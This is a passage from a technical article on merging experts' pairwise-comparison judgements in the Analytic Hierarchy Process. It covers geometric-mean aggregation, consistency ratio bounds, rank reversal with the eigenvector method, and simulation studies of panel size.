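- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap their sets of judgements with one another.
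- Systematicity: the collective judgement on each proposition depends only on the individual judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A set of judgements is rational here if it is complete (it includes each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never includes both) and deductively closed (it includes whatever its members entail). List and Pettit prove that no rule satisfying the three conditions always produces a rational collective set.

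Some ways round this theorem carry over to medians. One is to give up universal domain. If the experts can be ordered so that their answers to each question only rise or only fall, the middle expert has the median answer to every question, so the group matrix is that expert's own consistent matrix. Experts with weights of 1:1:1, 4:2:1 and 16:4:1 can be ordered this way, and their medians give 4:2:1. The experts with weights of 8:1:1, 8:8:1 and 1:1:1 cannot, because each of them is the odd one out on a different question.

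Another way is to vote on some propositions first and deduce the rest. This always gives a consistent result, but List warns that whoever sets the order can influence it. In the 8:1:1 example, the analyst's choice of which comparison to deduce determines which expert's weights the group adopts. Taking the medians for a12 and a23 and deducing a13 gives 1:1:1. Starting with a12 and a13 gives 8:8:1, and starting with a23 and a13 gives 8:1:1.

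### Why the geometric mean escapes

The geometric mean seems to do what List and Pettit prove impossible. It works for any complete, consistent matrices, and it treats all the experts alike when they have equal influence. It calculates each entry of the group matrix only from the experts' answers to that comparison, using the same formula for every entry. Yet the group matrix is complete and consistent.

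The likeness to voting ends here, because List and Pettit restrict their theorem to judgements that are "on or off", with no degrees, such as a court's finding on whether a contract is valid. A panel comparing ratios can settle on a value that none of its members gave. In the 8:1:1 example, the geometric means are 2, 2 and 4, although every answer from the three experts was 1 or 8.

The theorem's conditions do apply if ratios are translated back into yes-or-no propositions, and the geometric mean then violates one of them, systematicity. Take the proposition that item 1 is at least twice as important as item 2. Only the expert whose weights are 8:1:1 accepts it, but the geometric mean of the experts' ratios is 2, so the group accepts it too. If that expert's weights were 2:1:1 instead, the votes would be the same, but the geometric mean would fall to 1.26 and the group would reject the proposition.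 The group's decision depends on how far each expert's ratio is above or below 2, which a yes-or-no vote does not record.

List also considers this kind of escape the most promising one for voting rules, but it can leave them open to strategic misreporting. A voting rule is safe from misreporting only if it decides each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone, and if extra support for a proposition never turns acceptance into rejection. The geometric mean can keep the group consistent because it uses the size of every answer, but this also leaves it open to exaggeration. If the expert with 8:1:1 claimed 64:1:1, the geometric mean for a12 would double from 2 to 4, while the median would stay at 1. Saaty's 1–9 scale limits such exaggeration but doesn't prevent it. An analyst who suspects that panel members have a stake in the result therefore has a reason to prefer the median,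 but should calculate the group matrix's CR before trusting the weights.

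## What happens when experts are only roughly consistent

Analysts normally accept any matrix with a CR of up to 0.1, but the proof that the geometric mean preserves perfect consistency covers only matrices with a CR of zero. AHP researchers took twelve years to settle whether merging acceptable matrices always gives an acceptable group matrix. It does if the experts give complete answers, the matrices are merged with the geometric mean, and each expert has one fixed level of influence. A bigger risk is that a group matrix can pass the test easily even when its members have judged badly.

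### The dispute over Xu's theorem

Xu stated in *On consistency of the weighted geometric mean complex judgement matrix* (2000) that if every expert's CR is at most 0.1, so is the CR of the group matrix. Xu offered this as a theoretical basis for using the geometric mean in group decisions.

Eight years later, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2008), in *Note on group consistency in analytic hierarchy process*, found a flaw in Xu's proof. They repaired it for three items. For the general case, they built a counterexample to Xu's method of proof, which left open whether the theorem itself was true. They advised researchers to ignore Xu's results for four or more items.

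Two groups proved it in 2012. Liu, Zhang and Wang gave one proof, according to Brunelli and Fedrizzi. Grošelj and Zadnik Stirn (2012) gave another in *Acceptable consistency of aggregated comparison matrices in analytic hierarchy process*. They also noticed that the dispute had been unnecessary, because Elsner, Johnson and Dias da Silva had solved a more general problem in 1988. The earlier result covers geometric means of any matrices of non-negative numbers, reciprocal or not, and pairwise comparison matrices are a special case.

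### Why the theorem is true

With three items, an expert's CR depends only on t = a13/(a12 × a23), and the group's t is the geometric mean of the experts' values of t. The expert who answers a12 = 2, a23 = 2 and a13 = 8 has t = 2 and a CR of 0.046. If a colleague answers 1/2, 4 and 4, her t is also 2, so the group's t is 2 and its CR is 0.046. If she answers 2, 2 and 2 instead, her t is 1/2 and her CR is still 0.046, but the merged answers are 2, 2 and 4, which are perfectly consistent. Merging therefore cancels errors in opposite directions but not errors in the same direction. The group's t always lies between the experts' lowest and highest values, so its CR cannot exceed the highest CR among the experts.

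For more items, the proof goes through the largest eigenvalue. Let λ_q be that of expert q's matrix, and w_i(q) the weight that the eigenvector method gives item i. By definition, for every row i,

Σ_j a_ij(q) × w_j(q) = λ_q × w_i(q)

Now try the geometric means of the experts' weights, v_i = w_i(1)^r_1 × … × w_i(m)^r_m, as weights for the group matrix. Multiplying row i of the group matrix by them gives

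Σ_j g_ij × v_j = Σ_j (a_ij(1) × w_j(1))^r_1 × … × (a_ij(m) × w_j(m))^r_m

Hölder's inequality says that a sum of geometric means is never larger than the geometric mean of the separate sums. The right-hand side is therefore at most

(λ_1 × w_i(1))^r_1 × … × (λ_m × w_i(m))^r_m = (λ_1^r_1 × … × λ_m^r_m) × v_i

So multiplying the trial weights by the group matrix enlarges none of them by more than the factor in brackets. For a matrix of positive numbers, that factor is then an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue. This is the inequality of Elsner and colleagues, applied to pairwise comparisons:

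λ_group ≤ λ_1^r_1 × … × λ_m^r_m

A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same influences, so λ_group is also at most r_1 × λ_1 + … + r_m × λ_m. For a given number of items, CI and CR are both linear in λ, so the group's CI and CR are at most the averages of the experts' values, weighted by influence.

Brunelli and Fedrizzi added this average to the earlier results. It is more useful than Xu's theorem because it covers panels in which some members fail. If four equally influential experts have CRs of 0.04 and a fifth has 0.30, the average is 0.092, so the group matrix must pass. Grošelj and Zadnik Stirn also give a sufficient condition for a group to pass when some members fail.

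The proof uses the same exponents throughout each row, so the theorem has the same limits as the result for perfect consistency. It can fail if an expert skips questions or has more influence on some pairs than on others, and it does not cover medians.

### The geometric consistency index

CI belongs to the eigenvector method. Analysts who use the row geometric mean often prefer the geometric consistency index, or GCI, which Crawford and Williams suggested in 1985. It adds up the squared gaps, in natural logarithms, between the expert's answers and the ratios of the fitted weights:

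GCI = 2/((n − 1)(n − 2)) × Σ_i<j (ln(a_ij × w_j/w_i))²

For answers of 2, 2 and 8, the fitted ratios differ from each answer by a factor of 2^(1/3), whose logarithm is 0.231. The squares of these three logarithms sum to 0.160, and the formula multiplies that sum by 1 for three items, so GCI is 0.160. *The geometric consistency index* gives limits for GCI that correspond to Saaty's limit for CR. With three items, both indices depend only on t, so a CR of 0.1 corresponds to a GCI of about 0.34 if the random index is 0.58.

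Escobar, Aguarón and Moreno-Jiménez proved the counterpart of Xu's theorem for the GCI in *A note on analytic hierarchy process group consistency* (2004), before Xu's own proof was challenged. Brunelli and Fedrizzi proved a stronger result with a very short argument. The GCI is proportional to the sum of (ln t)² over every set of three items. The group's ln t is the weighted average of the experts' values, and the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. So the group's GCI, like its CR, is at most the weighted average of the experts' values.

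### Indices without the guarantee

Brunelli and Fedrizzi ask the same question of inconsistency indices in general. Let I be any index for which higher scores mean more inconsistency, and let G be the geometric mean of the experts' matrices A_1 to A_m. They define three "boundary properties", each of which must hold for every panel and every choice of influences:

- Lower bounded: I(G) ≥ min{I(A_1), …, I(A_m)}
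- Upper bounded: I(G) ≤ max{I(A_1), …, I(A_m)}
- Strongly upper bounded: I(G) ≤ r_1 × I(A_1) + … + r_m × I(A_m)

None of the nine indices they examine is lower bounded. On the other two properties, the indices differ:

| Index | Basis of the score | Upper bounded | Strongly upper bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI | Largest eigenvalue | Yes | Yes |
| GCI | Squared gaps from the fitted weights, in logarithms | Yes | Yes |
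| CI* | Average of t + 1/t − 2 over all sets of three items | Yes | Yes |
| I_CD | Geometric mean of the larger of t and 1/t | Yes | Yes |
| K | 1 minus the smaller of t and 1/t, for the worst set of three | Yes | No |
| RE | Squared gaps as a share of the squared answers, in logarithms | No | No |
| GW | Differences between the rescaled columns and the weights | No | No |
| HCI | Harmonic mean of the column sums | No | No |
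| NI | Largest gap between an answer and the fitted ratio | No | No |

K does not satisfy the strong bound because it cannot exceed 1. In Brunelli and Fedrizzi's example, one expert has t = 729 and K = 0.999, and the other is perfectly consistent. Merging their judgements reduces t to 27, but K falls only to 0.96, far above the members' average of 0.5.

With the last four indices, a group can score worse than every one of its members. Brunelli and Fedrizzi show this for RE with two experts who compare three items. The scores below follow from their matrices:

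| | a12 | a23 | a13 | RE | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Second expert | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Group | 2.83 | 2.65 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The group's CR lies between the two experts' values, but its RE is worse than both. RE is a fraction, and its numerator, the squared gaps, also lies between the experts' values. The group's RE is higher because the denominator falls further, since the experts' strongest answers concern different pairs and merging moderates both. This example is therefore poor support for the claim that two-phase methods create inconsistency, as the contradiction in the group matrix is smaller than the second expert's own.

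An index lacks the upper bound if its score rises and then falls as an expert's answers all become steadily more extreme. The matrix at the peak is a geometric mean of a milder version and a more extreme one, and it scores worse than either. The same argument works if only one answer moves away from its consistent value. An index without such peaks can still lack the upper bound. Brunelli and Fedrizzi describe one that also meets their other basic requirements, but it gives two matrices a score of 2.77 each and their geometric mean a score of 3.47.

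An analyst who reports that a group "became less consistent" therefore needs to say which index they used. Measured by CR or GCI, the indices AHP users are most likely to see, a group cannot be less consistent than its least consistent member.

### Bad judgements that cancel

The missing lower bound matters more in practice. Brunelli and Fedrizzi's two cyclic experts, whose opposite answers merge into a matrix of ones, are the extreme case. One of them answers a12 = 1/9, a23 = 1/9 and a13 = 9, so t is 729, the highest value possible on Saaty's scale for three items. Both experts have a CR of 6.1, which is 61 times the limit, but the group's CR is zero.

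Changing the index cannot prevent this. Transposing any inconsistent matrix, which replaces each entry a_ij with a_ji, gives another inconsistent matrix. If the two are merged with equal influence, each entry of the group matrix is √(a_ij × a_ji), which is 1 by reciprocity, so the group matrix is fully consistent. Any index that gives its lowest score only to consistent matrices will therefore score the group lower than either member, which means it cannot be lower bounded.

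An analyst could get the swapped matrix from a second expert who held exactly the same opinions as the first but misread the direction of every question. Merging the two matrices would remove the first expert's contradictions, along with all the information in their answers.

Usually the cancellation is only partial, which can make it harder to notice. Suppose the two cyclic experts join the one who answered 2, 2 and 8, and all three have equal influence. The newcomers' answers cancel, so the merged answers are the cube roots of the original ones, or 1.26, 1.26 and 2. By CR, the panel has improved about ninefold, from 0.046 to 0.005. But the weights have changed from 0.643, 0.255 and 0.101 to 0.440, 0.323 and 0.237, because two people who contradicted themselves completely have pulled every ratio towards 1. Saaty and Özdemir (2015) warn in *How Many Judges Should There Be in a Group?* that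 adding less able judges can dilute the accuracy of a good one, and CR does not detect that here.

Cancellation can also help. If the true ratios are 2, 2 and 4, and one expert overstates the last as 8 while another understates it as 2, the merged answers are exactly right. When experts are estimating the same quantities and their errors are independent, averaging should make the weights more accurate. The low CR then comes from a real improvement, but the CR alone is not enough to tell that panel from the one with the cyclic experts.

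Meixner, Haas and Pöchtrager (2016), in *AHP Group Decision Making and Clustering*, merged the judgements of 20 people on five attributes. The individual consistency ratios (CRs) ranged from 0.004 to 0.096, and the group's was 0.002, lower than that of the most consistent member. The members also disagreed with one another, giving the first attribute weights from 0.055 to 0.282.

Everyone in that panel had passed. Schmidt, Babac and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring patients' priorities using the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, studied which information people affected by rare diseases wanted from a website. Nine of the 31 participants whose answers they merged had CRs above 0.1 for the four main categories. The geometric mean of all 31 matrices still had a CR of only 0.0045, about a tenth of the average among the 22 who passed (0.049). The group's CR was higher when they merged the answers by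 median (0.068) or arithmetic mean (0.075).

### Large panels

In *An experiment on the consistency of aggregated comparison matrices in AHP* (2006), Aull-Hyde, Erdogan and Duke asked when a group matrix passes the consistency test even though some or all of its members' matrices fail. They used Monte Carlo simulation, generating many artificial panels at random and calculating the result for each. When a panel was large enough, the geometric mean of its matrices had acceptable consistency whatever the members' own scores, so they concluded that group consistency is "a non-issue" above that size. The size required depended on the number of items compared.

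An earlier simulation gives an idea of how large the panel must be. Pet-Edwards, Armacost and Nayani (1996), in *Exploratory Analysis of Mean Group Random Indices and Consistency*, had noticed that larger groups seemed more consistent in their own AHP work, and suspected that averaging was responsible rather than any greater wisdom. They simulated people who answer entirely at random, with each of the 17 values on Saaty's scale equally likely. For each combination of panel size and number of items, they generated 1,000 panels, merged the matrices by geometric mean and averaged the resulting CIs. The last row here gives the CI at which CR reaches 0.1, using Saaty's random indices of 0.58, 1.24 and 1.45:

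| People answering at random | 3 items | 6 items | 9 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.519 | 1.268 | 1.436 |
| 2 | 0.241 | 0.539 | 0.644 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.195 | 0.232 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| 30 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Usual limit | 0.058 | 0.124 | 0.145 |

If panel members answer at random, the average panel of seven fails the usual consistency test, but the average panel of ten passes with a group CR of about 0.07 or 0.08. This holds for every matrix size from three to nine items.

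Pet-Edwards and colleagues describe the fall in average CI as exponential, but their figures fit an inverse relationship with panel size better. For six items, the average CI multiplied by the number of people is 0.90 for a panel of ten and 0.89 for a panel of 100. This is expected because the variance of an average of independent errors is inversely proportional to their number, and CI is roughly proportional to the squared error when errors are small.

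They suggest that groups may need a stricter CI limit, based on random panels of the same size. For five experts comparing six items, the limit would be about 0.02 instead of 0.12. This limit is fairer, but it would not catch the two cyclic experts, whose group matrix has a CI of zero.

The simulations also assume that experts' errors are independent, so Aull-Hyde and colleagues go too far in calling the consistency of a large group "guaranteed". If 100 experts all give the same inconsistent answers, the group matrix will match theirs and have the same CR. The scale itself can cause such shared errors. If three items really matter in the proportions 81:9:1, the correct answers are 9, 9 and 81, but the scale stops at 9. Every careful expert will answer 9, 9 and 9, and CR will be 0.48 however many experts there are.

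A large panel's group CR is therefore more informative when it is high than when it is low. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Infrastructure Preparedness for Autonomous Vehicles in Rural Areas*, provide an example of each. They surveyed 40 people, 36 of them graduate researchers, about what makes rural roads ready for self-driving vehicles, and tested the merged matrices for consistency. The matrix comparing lane markings, road condition and communications had a CR of 0.006, which they describe as "exceptional logical consistency". But if 40 people compared three items at random, their group CR would average about 0.02, and a normal approximation suggests that about two in five such panels would score 0.006 or lower. The respondents may have answered carefully, but the low CR is very little evidence that they did.

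The second matrix, comparing three measures of road condition, had a CR of 0.125. Li and colleagues relaxed the limit to 0.15 and attributed the inconsistency to genuine differences in perspective among the experts. Differences in perspective cannot explain it, because consistent experts who disagree still produce a consistent geometric mean. Since the group's CR is at most the average of its members' CRs, the 40 respondents' CRs must have averaged at least 0.125. Only about one random panel in a hundred would have a CR that high, so many respondents probably made errors in the same direction. A confusing question or a misunderstood measure could cause this, so it would be worth asking the respondents about the comparison before using the weights.

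Publishing individual CRs would settle much of this and need not expose anyone's opinions. *Support usability, institutional trust, and psychological adaptation among international students* reports CRs for its merged matrices but reasonably withholds the individual matrices, because answers from a small expert panel might identify the people who gave them. The range of the experts' CRs, or just how many exceed 0.1, would reveal far less about any one person and would show whether the panel's members had judged consistently before the geometric mean smoothed their answers.

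## When the order of merging changes the weights or the winner

Even when the group matrix is consistent, AIJ and AIP could give different weights from the same answers, and the group's weights could contradict something every expert agrees on. For a single matrix, neither can happen if the analyst uses geometric averages at every step. Both problems can arise when the calculation includes an arithmetic average, which can enter when the analyst merges weights, when the AHP adds up scores across criteria, or inside the eigenvector method.

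### Why the two orders can agree

Suppose every expert answers every question and has one fixed influence, and the analyst derives weights with the row geometric mean. Under AIJ, item i's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of row i in the group matrix. Writing out each group entry and collecting the factors by expert gives

(g_i1 × … × g_in)^(1/n) = [(a_i1(1) × … × a_in(1))^(1/n)]^r_1 × … × [(a_i1(m) × … × a_in(m))^(1/n)]^r_m

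Each square bracket is one expert's row geometric mean, so the right-hand side is what AIP calculates when it uses a geometric average. Rescaling an expert's weights to sum to 1 multiplies them all by the same number, which cancels when the analyst rescales the group's weights. In logarithms, AIJ averages over the experts and then along the row, while AIP averages in the opposite order, and the result is the same.

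Experts do not have to be consistent for the two orders of merging to give the same weights. When the two cyclic experts joined the one who answered 2, 2 and 8, AIJ gave weights of 0.440, 0.323 and 0.237. Each cyclic expert's own weights are all one third, and taking the geometric means of all three experts' weights, then rescaling, gives exactly the same result as AIJ.

Taking the geometric mean of the experts' weights also preserves unanimous preferences. If every expert gives item i at least as much weight as item j, the group does too.

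When every expert is perfectly consistent, taking the geometric mean of their judgements and then deriving weights gives the same relative weights as deriving each expert's weights first and then taking their geometric mean. This holds for any reasonable way of deriving weights, including the eigenvector method, because each entry of the group matrix is then the ratio of the geometric means of the experts' weights for the two items compared.

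### Averaging weights arithmetically

For the two consistent experts with opposite weights, 4:2:1 and 1:2:4, geometric AIJ gives each item a third. The arithmetic mean of their weights is 0.357, 0.286 and 0.357, which puts item 2 last even though the experts' comparisons of it with each other item cancel out. With weights of 6:3:1 and 1:3:6, the arithmetic means are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, so item 2 is again last, but the geometric means put it first, with 0.380 against 0.310 for each of the others.

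Krejčí and Stoklasa (2018) point out in *Aggregation in the analytic hierarchy process* that the arithmetic result also depends on how the analyst scales the weights before averaging. Since only the ratios between weights matter, the analyst could equally set item 1's weight to 1 for both experts. The weights are then 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for one expert and 1, 2 and 4 for the other, and their arithmetic means are 1, 1.25 and 2.125, which puts item 3 first. Setting item 3's weight to 1 instead puts item 1 first. The geometric mean gives all three items equal weights whichever scaling is used.

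One outlying expert can noticeably change a merged weight. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, four of five experts give the last of four criteria a weight between 0.039 and 0.053, and the fifth gives it 0.218. The arithmetic mean of the five weights is 0.081, and the rescaled geometric mean is 0.066. They also propose a robust geometric mean that reduces the influence of experts far from the majority. In this example it reduces the outlier's influence to almost nothing, and the weight falls to 0.046. Each expert's influence is still the same for every criterion, so the merged ratios stay consistent.

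Forman and Peniwati note that the arithmetic mean is simpler and more familiar, and that it corresponds to a hierarchy in which the individuals form their own level. If each person had divided 100 points among the items, the total would be meaningful and the average allocation would be a natural summary. People who answer ratio questions never set a total, so this argument is weaker for them. The arithmetic mean of weights also preserves any preference that all the experts share, so an item that every expert weights above another stays above it. However, it makes the two orders of merging disagree even when every expert is perfectly consistent.

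### Adding up scores across criteria

R. Ramanathan and L. S. Ganesh started the argument about unanimity in 1994. According to *My part is bigger than yours* (2024), they favoured AIP because it satisfies the Pareto principle with the eigenvector method, while AIJ does not. Their example had three options and five criteria. Forman and Peniwati's simpler example, with its answers of 99 to 1, compares only two options, so every method derives the same weights from each matrix. AIJ's violation of the Pareto principle therefore does not depend on the eigenvector method.

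The reversal there comes from the last step of the AHP, which takes a weighted arithmetic average of each option's scores across criteria. Merging geometrically before this step can give a different result from merging after it.

An analyst could instead multiply the scores, raising each to the power of its criterion's weight. The order of merging then makes no difference if everybody weights the criteria alike. In Forman and Peniwati's example, multiplying also changes the individuals' preferences. Two of the three people now favour A1 by a factor of 1.77, and the third favours A2 by 3.30. The group favours A2 by 1.02, which doesn't overturn a unanimous preference because the individuals disagree. If people weight the criteria differently, the order can matter even with multiplication, because each person's criterion weights act as exponents on that person's own scores.

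In a hierarchy, "AIP" can mean merging the experts' final scores, or merging their weights in each matrix and then calculating one set of final scores. Forman and Peniwati list these as separate methods and use the name for merging final scores. Of the two, only merging final scores protects unanimous preferences. With geometric averages throughout, merging weights matrix by matrix gives the same result as AIJ and therefore the same reversal.

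### A unanimous winner that loses

With the eigenvector method, the winner can change even when each expert supplies only one matrix. An item can have the highest weight for every expert but lose first place when the analyst merges the matrices before deriving weights. Pérez and Mokotoff (2016) call this "strong rank reversal". Their example, which Bozóki and Csató reproduce, has two experts and five items.

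The first expert calls every pair equal with three exceptions: item 1 is twice as important as item 3, item 2 is twice as important as item 4, and item 3 is twice as important as item 5. The second expert's answers are the same with items 3 and 5 exchanged. In the group matrix, item 1 is √2 times as important as items 3 and 5, item 2 is twice as important as item 4, and all other pairs are equal. With weights scaled to sum to 100, the results are:

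| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, eigenvector | 23.1 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 0.048 |
| Second expert, eigenvector | 23.1 | 22.4 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 20.3 | 0.048 |
| AIP, geometric mean | 23.1 | 22.5 | 18.7 | 17.0 | 18.7 | – |
| AIJ, eigenvector | 22.7 | 23.1 | 18.4 | 17.4 | 18.4 | 0.017 |
| AIJ, row geometric mean | 22.8 | 22.8 | 18.5 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 0.017 |

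Item 1 ranks first in both experts' weights and under AIP, but item 2 ranks first under AIJ. All three matrices pass Saaty's test easily (the random index for five items is 1.12). The group's CR is little more than a third of each expert's, so an analyst who looked only at CR would see an improvement.

The eigenvector equation shows where the reversal comes from. It makes λ × w_i equal to the sum of a_ij × w_j along the row. For the first expert, the rows of items 1 and 2 differ in only two places, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

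λ(w_1 − w_2) = w_3 − w_4

Item 3 is heavier than item 4 because it beats item 5, so item 1 comes out ahead. The same happens for the second expert, with item 5 in place of item 3. For the group, the equation becomes

λ(w_1 − w_2) = (√2 − 1)(w_3 + w_5) − w_4

which is 0.414 × 36.8 − 17.4, or about −2.2, so item 2 leads. Two answers of √2 have the same product as one answer of 2, and the row geometric mean uses only the product, which is why it ties items 1 and 2 for both experts and for the group. But the two answers exceed 1 by a total of only 0.83, and the eigenvector method adds.

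Each product a_ij × w_j is an estimate of item i's weight from its comparison with item j. The eigenvector method takes the arithmetic mean of these estimates, and the row geometric mean method takes their geometric mean. So an analyst who merges the experts' matrices by geometric mean and then uses the eigenvector method mixes the two kinds of average.

### Right-left asymmetry

Csató traced the reversal to the eigenvector method's sensitivity to whether experts judge how much better or how much worse one item is than another. Johnson, Beine and Wang had identified this sensitivity, known as right-left asymmetry, in 1979. Reversing the question replaces each entry of the matrix A with its reciprocal. The right eigenvector of the reversed matrix is the left eigenvector of A, which satisfies **w**A = λ**w**. The reciprocals of the left eigenvector's entries are an equally defensible set of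 weights, and with four or more items they can differ from the weights given by the right eigenvector of A.

In the five-item example, if we ask both experts the reversed question and take reciprocals of the resulting weights, item 2 comes first for each expert but item 1 comes first for the group. With the original question, both experts also agree on a winner that doesn't come first for the group, but that winner is a different item.

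Csató's "inversion" axiom requires the ranking to reverse when every answer is reversed. He proves that a method which breaks this axiom must also break aggregation invariance, provided it ignores how the items are labelled. Suppose a matrix and its reverse both rank item i above item j. If one expert gives the first matrix and another gives the reverse, both experts' weights favour i. But their answers are exact opposites, so every entry of the group matrix is 1 and the group must rank the items equally.

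His four-item matrix shows that this can happen at an acceptable CR of 0.06:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 9 |
| Item 4 | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/9 | 1 |

The eigenvector method gives item 2 a weight of 35.0 out of 100 and item 1 a weight of 32.4. From the reversed matrix, it gives item 2 a weight of 9.05 and item 1 a weight of 8.86, so item 2 is ahead again.

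The second expert ranks item 4, with a weight of 71, above item 2. Csató changes this by multiplying that expert's comparisons of items 1 and 2 with items 3 and 4 by nine. The eigenvector method then multiplies the weights of items 1 and 2 by nine relative to the others, while the ratio between items 1 and 2 stays the same. Both experts now rank item 2 first, but the group matrix gives weights of 3:3:1:1, so items 1 and 2 tie. Raising the first expert's comparisons of item 1 with every other item by 5% puts item 1 first in the group ranking, even though both experts still rank item 2 first.

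In this example the group matrix is perfectly consistent both before and after the 5% change, so a CR of zero does not show that the group ranking reflects a preference its members share.

Such a reversal cannot happen with three items, because the eigenvector method and the row geometric mean then give the same weights. For larger matrices, the row geometric mean satisfies the axiom of aggregation invariance. *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom* (2017) bases its case for the method mainly on that axiom.

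### An expert with no preferences

*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) shows that the eigenvector ranking can also change when all the judgements are made stronger by raising them to the same power. This matters for groups as well as single experts, because merging often changes the intensity of preferences. For example, if two experts have equal influence and one calls every pair equal, each entry of the group matrix is the square root of the other expert's answer.

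Bozóki and Csató give a seven-item matrix in which every answer between different items is either p or 1/p. The eigenvector method ranks item 2 first when p is 4, but item 1 first when p is 2. Suppose one expert answers with p = 4 and a second has no preferences, and so answers 1 throughout. Taking the geometric mean of their answers gives the matrix with p = 2, so the second expert changes the winner. This case is less worrying than the others because the first expert's CR is 0.65, and any analyst who checked the matrix would send it back.

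### How much the reversal matters

Saaty and his colleagues have defended the eigenvector method since the 1980s. Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri summarise their argument in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*. An item can dominate another directly, through a third item, or along a longer chain, and the eigenvector averages its dominance over chains of every length. Saaty and Luis Vargas concluded that no other method captures the order inherent in inconsistent answers.

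But the row geometric mean also uses indirect comparisons. In logarithms, its y_i − y_j is the average of b_ik + b_kj over all items k, which counts the direct comparison twice and each route through a third item once. The argument from chains therefore supports the eigenvector as a sensible summary but not as the only one, and it does not cover panels.

A better defence is that weights are estimates. *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method* (Csató, 2022) reports Tomashevskii's view that nobody should rank items without considering the errors in their weights. Tomashevskii also holds that the right and left eigenvectors give different rankings only when those errors are large. Kazibudzki (2022) goes further and calls evidence of rank reversal erroneous if it treats the weights as exact values.

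This is a fair reply to the five-item example. The experts' weights for items 1 and 2 differ by only 0.6 out of 100, so it is sensible to conclude that the items are about equally important. But if the reply is right, much ordinary practice is wrong too, since organisations use the AHP to pick a winner. The gaps are also not always tiny. In one of Csató's five-item matrices, with a CR of just under 0.1, the usual eigenvector puts item 5 ahead of item 2 by 38.1 to 33.2. Reversing the question puts item 2 ahead by 37.8 to 33.4.

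The methods converge as the answers become more consistent. Bernasconi and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Christian Genest and Louis-Paul Rivest that, when errors are independent and have equal variance, the gap between the eigenvector and the row geometric mean is of the order of the squared error. Halving the errors should therefore cut the gap to about a quarter of its size.

Csató measured the differences in 18 million simulated matrices. For each one, he drew random weights for four to nine items, calculated the consistent matrix and shifted each entry by a random amount of up to one, two or three steps on Saaty's scale. When CR was below 0.1, the row geometric mean lay almost midway between the weights from the two directions of questioning. With seven or more items and a CR near 0.1, the average rank correlation between the two directions (Kendall's tau) was about 0.9, so they disagreed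 on the order of roughly one pair of items in twenty. An earlier simulation by Ishizaka and Lusti, with 2,500 matrices, had found only slight differences in ranking, all between items with close weights. Csató's example with the gap of almost five points contradicts the finding that only items with close weights are affected.

These figures concern one matrix at a time. Bozóki and Csató found no study of how often the eigenvector method gives a group a different winner from its members' unanimous first choice. This is probably uncommon, because the experts must all favour the same item by margins small enough for a second-order effect to reverse, and a large panel with varied opinions will seldom agree that closely. That is a guess, but an analyst can check a real panel by deriving the weights both ways and seeing whether the winner changes.

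### What real panels show

Le Pira, Inturri and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling consensus building in Delphi practices for participated transport planning*, compared AIJ and AIP using the judgements of a seven-person panel in Catania, Sicily. Five university experts, a member of a cyclists' association and an employee of the municipal transport company ranked five ways to promote cycling, from a network of cycle routes to a bike-sharing service. Each panellist made 79 pairwise comparisons.

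AIJ and AIP produced the same ranking, with 30 km/h zones first and the cycling network second. Le Pira and colleagues measured how well it matched the members' own rankings by scoring each pair of options +1 if a member agreed with the group on the order and −1 if not. The average score was 0.74 for both methods, equivalent to agreement on about 87% of pairs. After the members saw anonymous summaries of one another's weights and revised their own, the average under AIP rose to 0.80.

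AIJ and AIP had to agree whatever the seven people answered, because Le Pira and colleagues used the row geometric mean and merged the weights geometrically at each level of the hierarchy. Their match is therefore not evidence about panels. The comparison with majority voting on each pair of options is more informative, because majority voting could have given a different ranking but did not.

In *Application of Analytic Hierarchy Process to Prioritize Urban Transport Options*, Yedla and Shrestha (2007) used a case study of cleaner transport in Delhi to test several ways of merging judgements against axioms from social choice theory. The geometric mean method performed poorly, although it is the most widely used. The choice of method can evidently matter in a full hierarchy, where scores add up across criteria.

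Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri (2014), in *Empirical properties of group preference aggregation methods employed in AHP*, looked at accuracy instead. They sorted the methods of merging judgements and weights into five main classes, each containing procedures that give identical or very similar results. They then used experimental data to separate random errors from systematic distortions in how people judge ratios, and found that the distortions affected the group's weights more.

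Their other paper models the distortion with a function that turns the true ratio w_i/w_j into the ratio a person reports, before any random error. Suppose the true weights are 4:2:1, and everyone on a panel reports a ratio of 2 correctly but reports 4 as 3. Their answers are then 2, 2 and 3. With the row geometric mean, AIJ and AIP both give weights of 0.540, 0.297 and 0.163, while the true weights are 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. When experts are estimating real quantities, a shared distortion may do more harm than the order of merging.

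## Fitting one set of weights to all judgements at once

Single-phase methods avoid the choice between AIJ and AIP by deriving the group's weights directly from all the experts' answers. The simplest is the pooled fit. It applies the least-squares rule behind the row geometric mean to a whole panel, and chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (ln a_ij(q) − ln w_i + ln w_j)²

The sum covers every expert q and every pair of items that the expert compared. Each term is the squared difference between the logarithms of one answer and the matching ratio of the group's weights. A skipped question adds no term, so the analyst can use incomplete matrices as they are.

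### The equations

Let b_ij(q) = log a_ij(q) and y_i = log w_i, and let n_ij be the number of experts who compared items i and j. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each y_i is zero, which gives one equation per item:

Σ_j n_ij × (y_i − y_j) = Σ_j Σ_q b_ij(q)

The right-hand side is the sum of all the answers that compare item i with another item. The left-hand side is the sum of the values that the group's weights imply for the same comparisons. The two sums must be equal for every item, so answers that put an item above its fitted weight exactly offset those that put it below.

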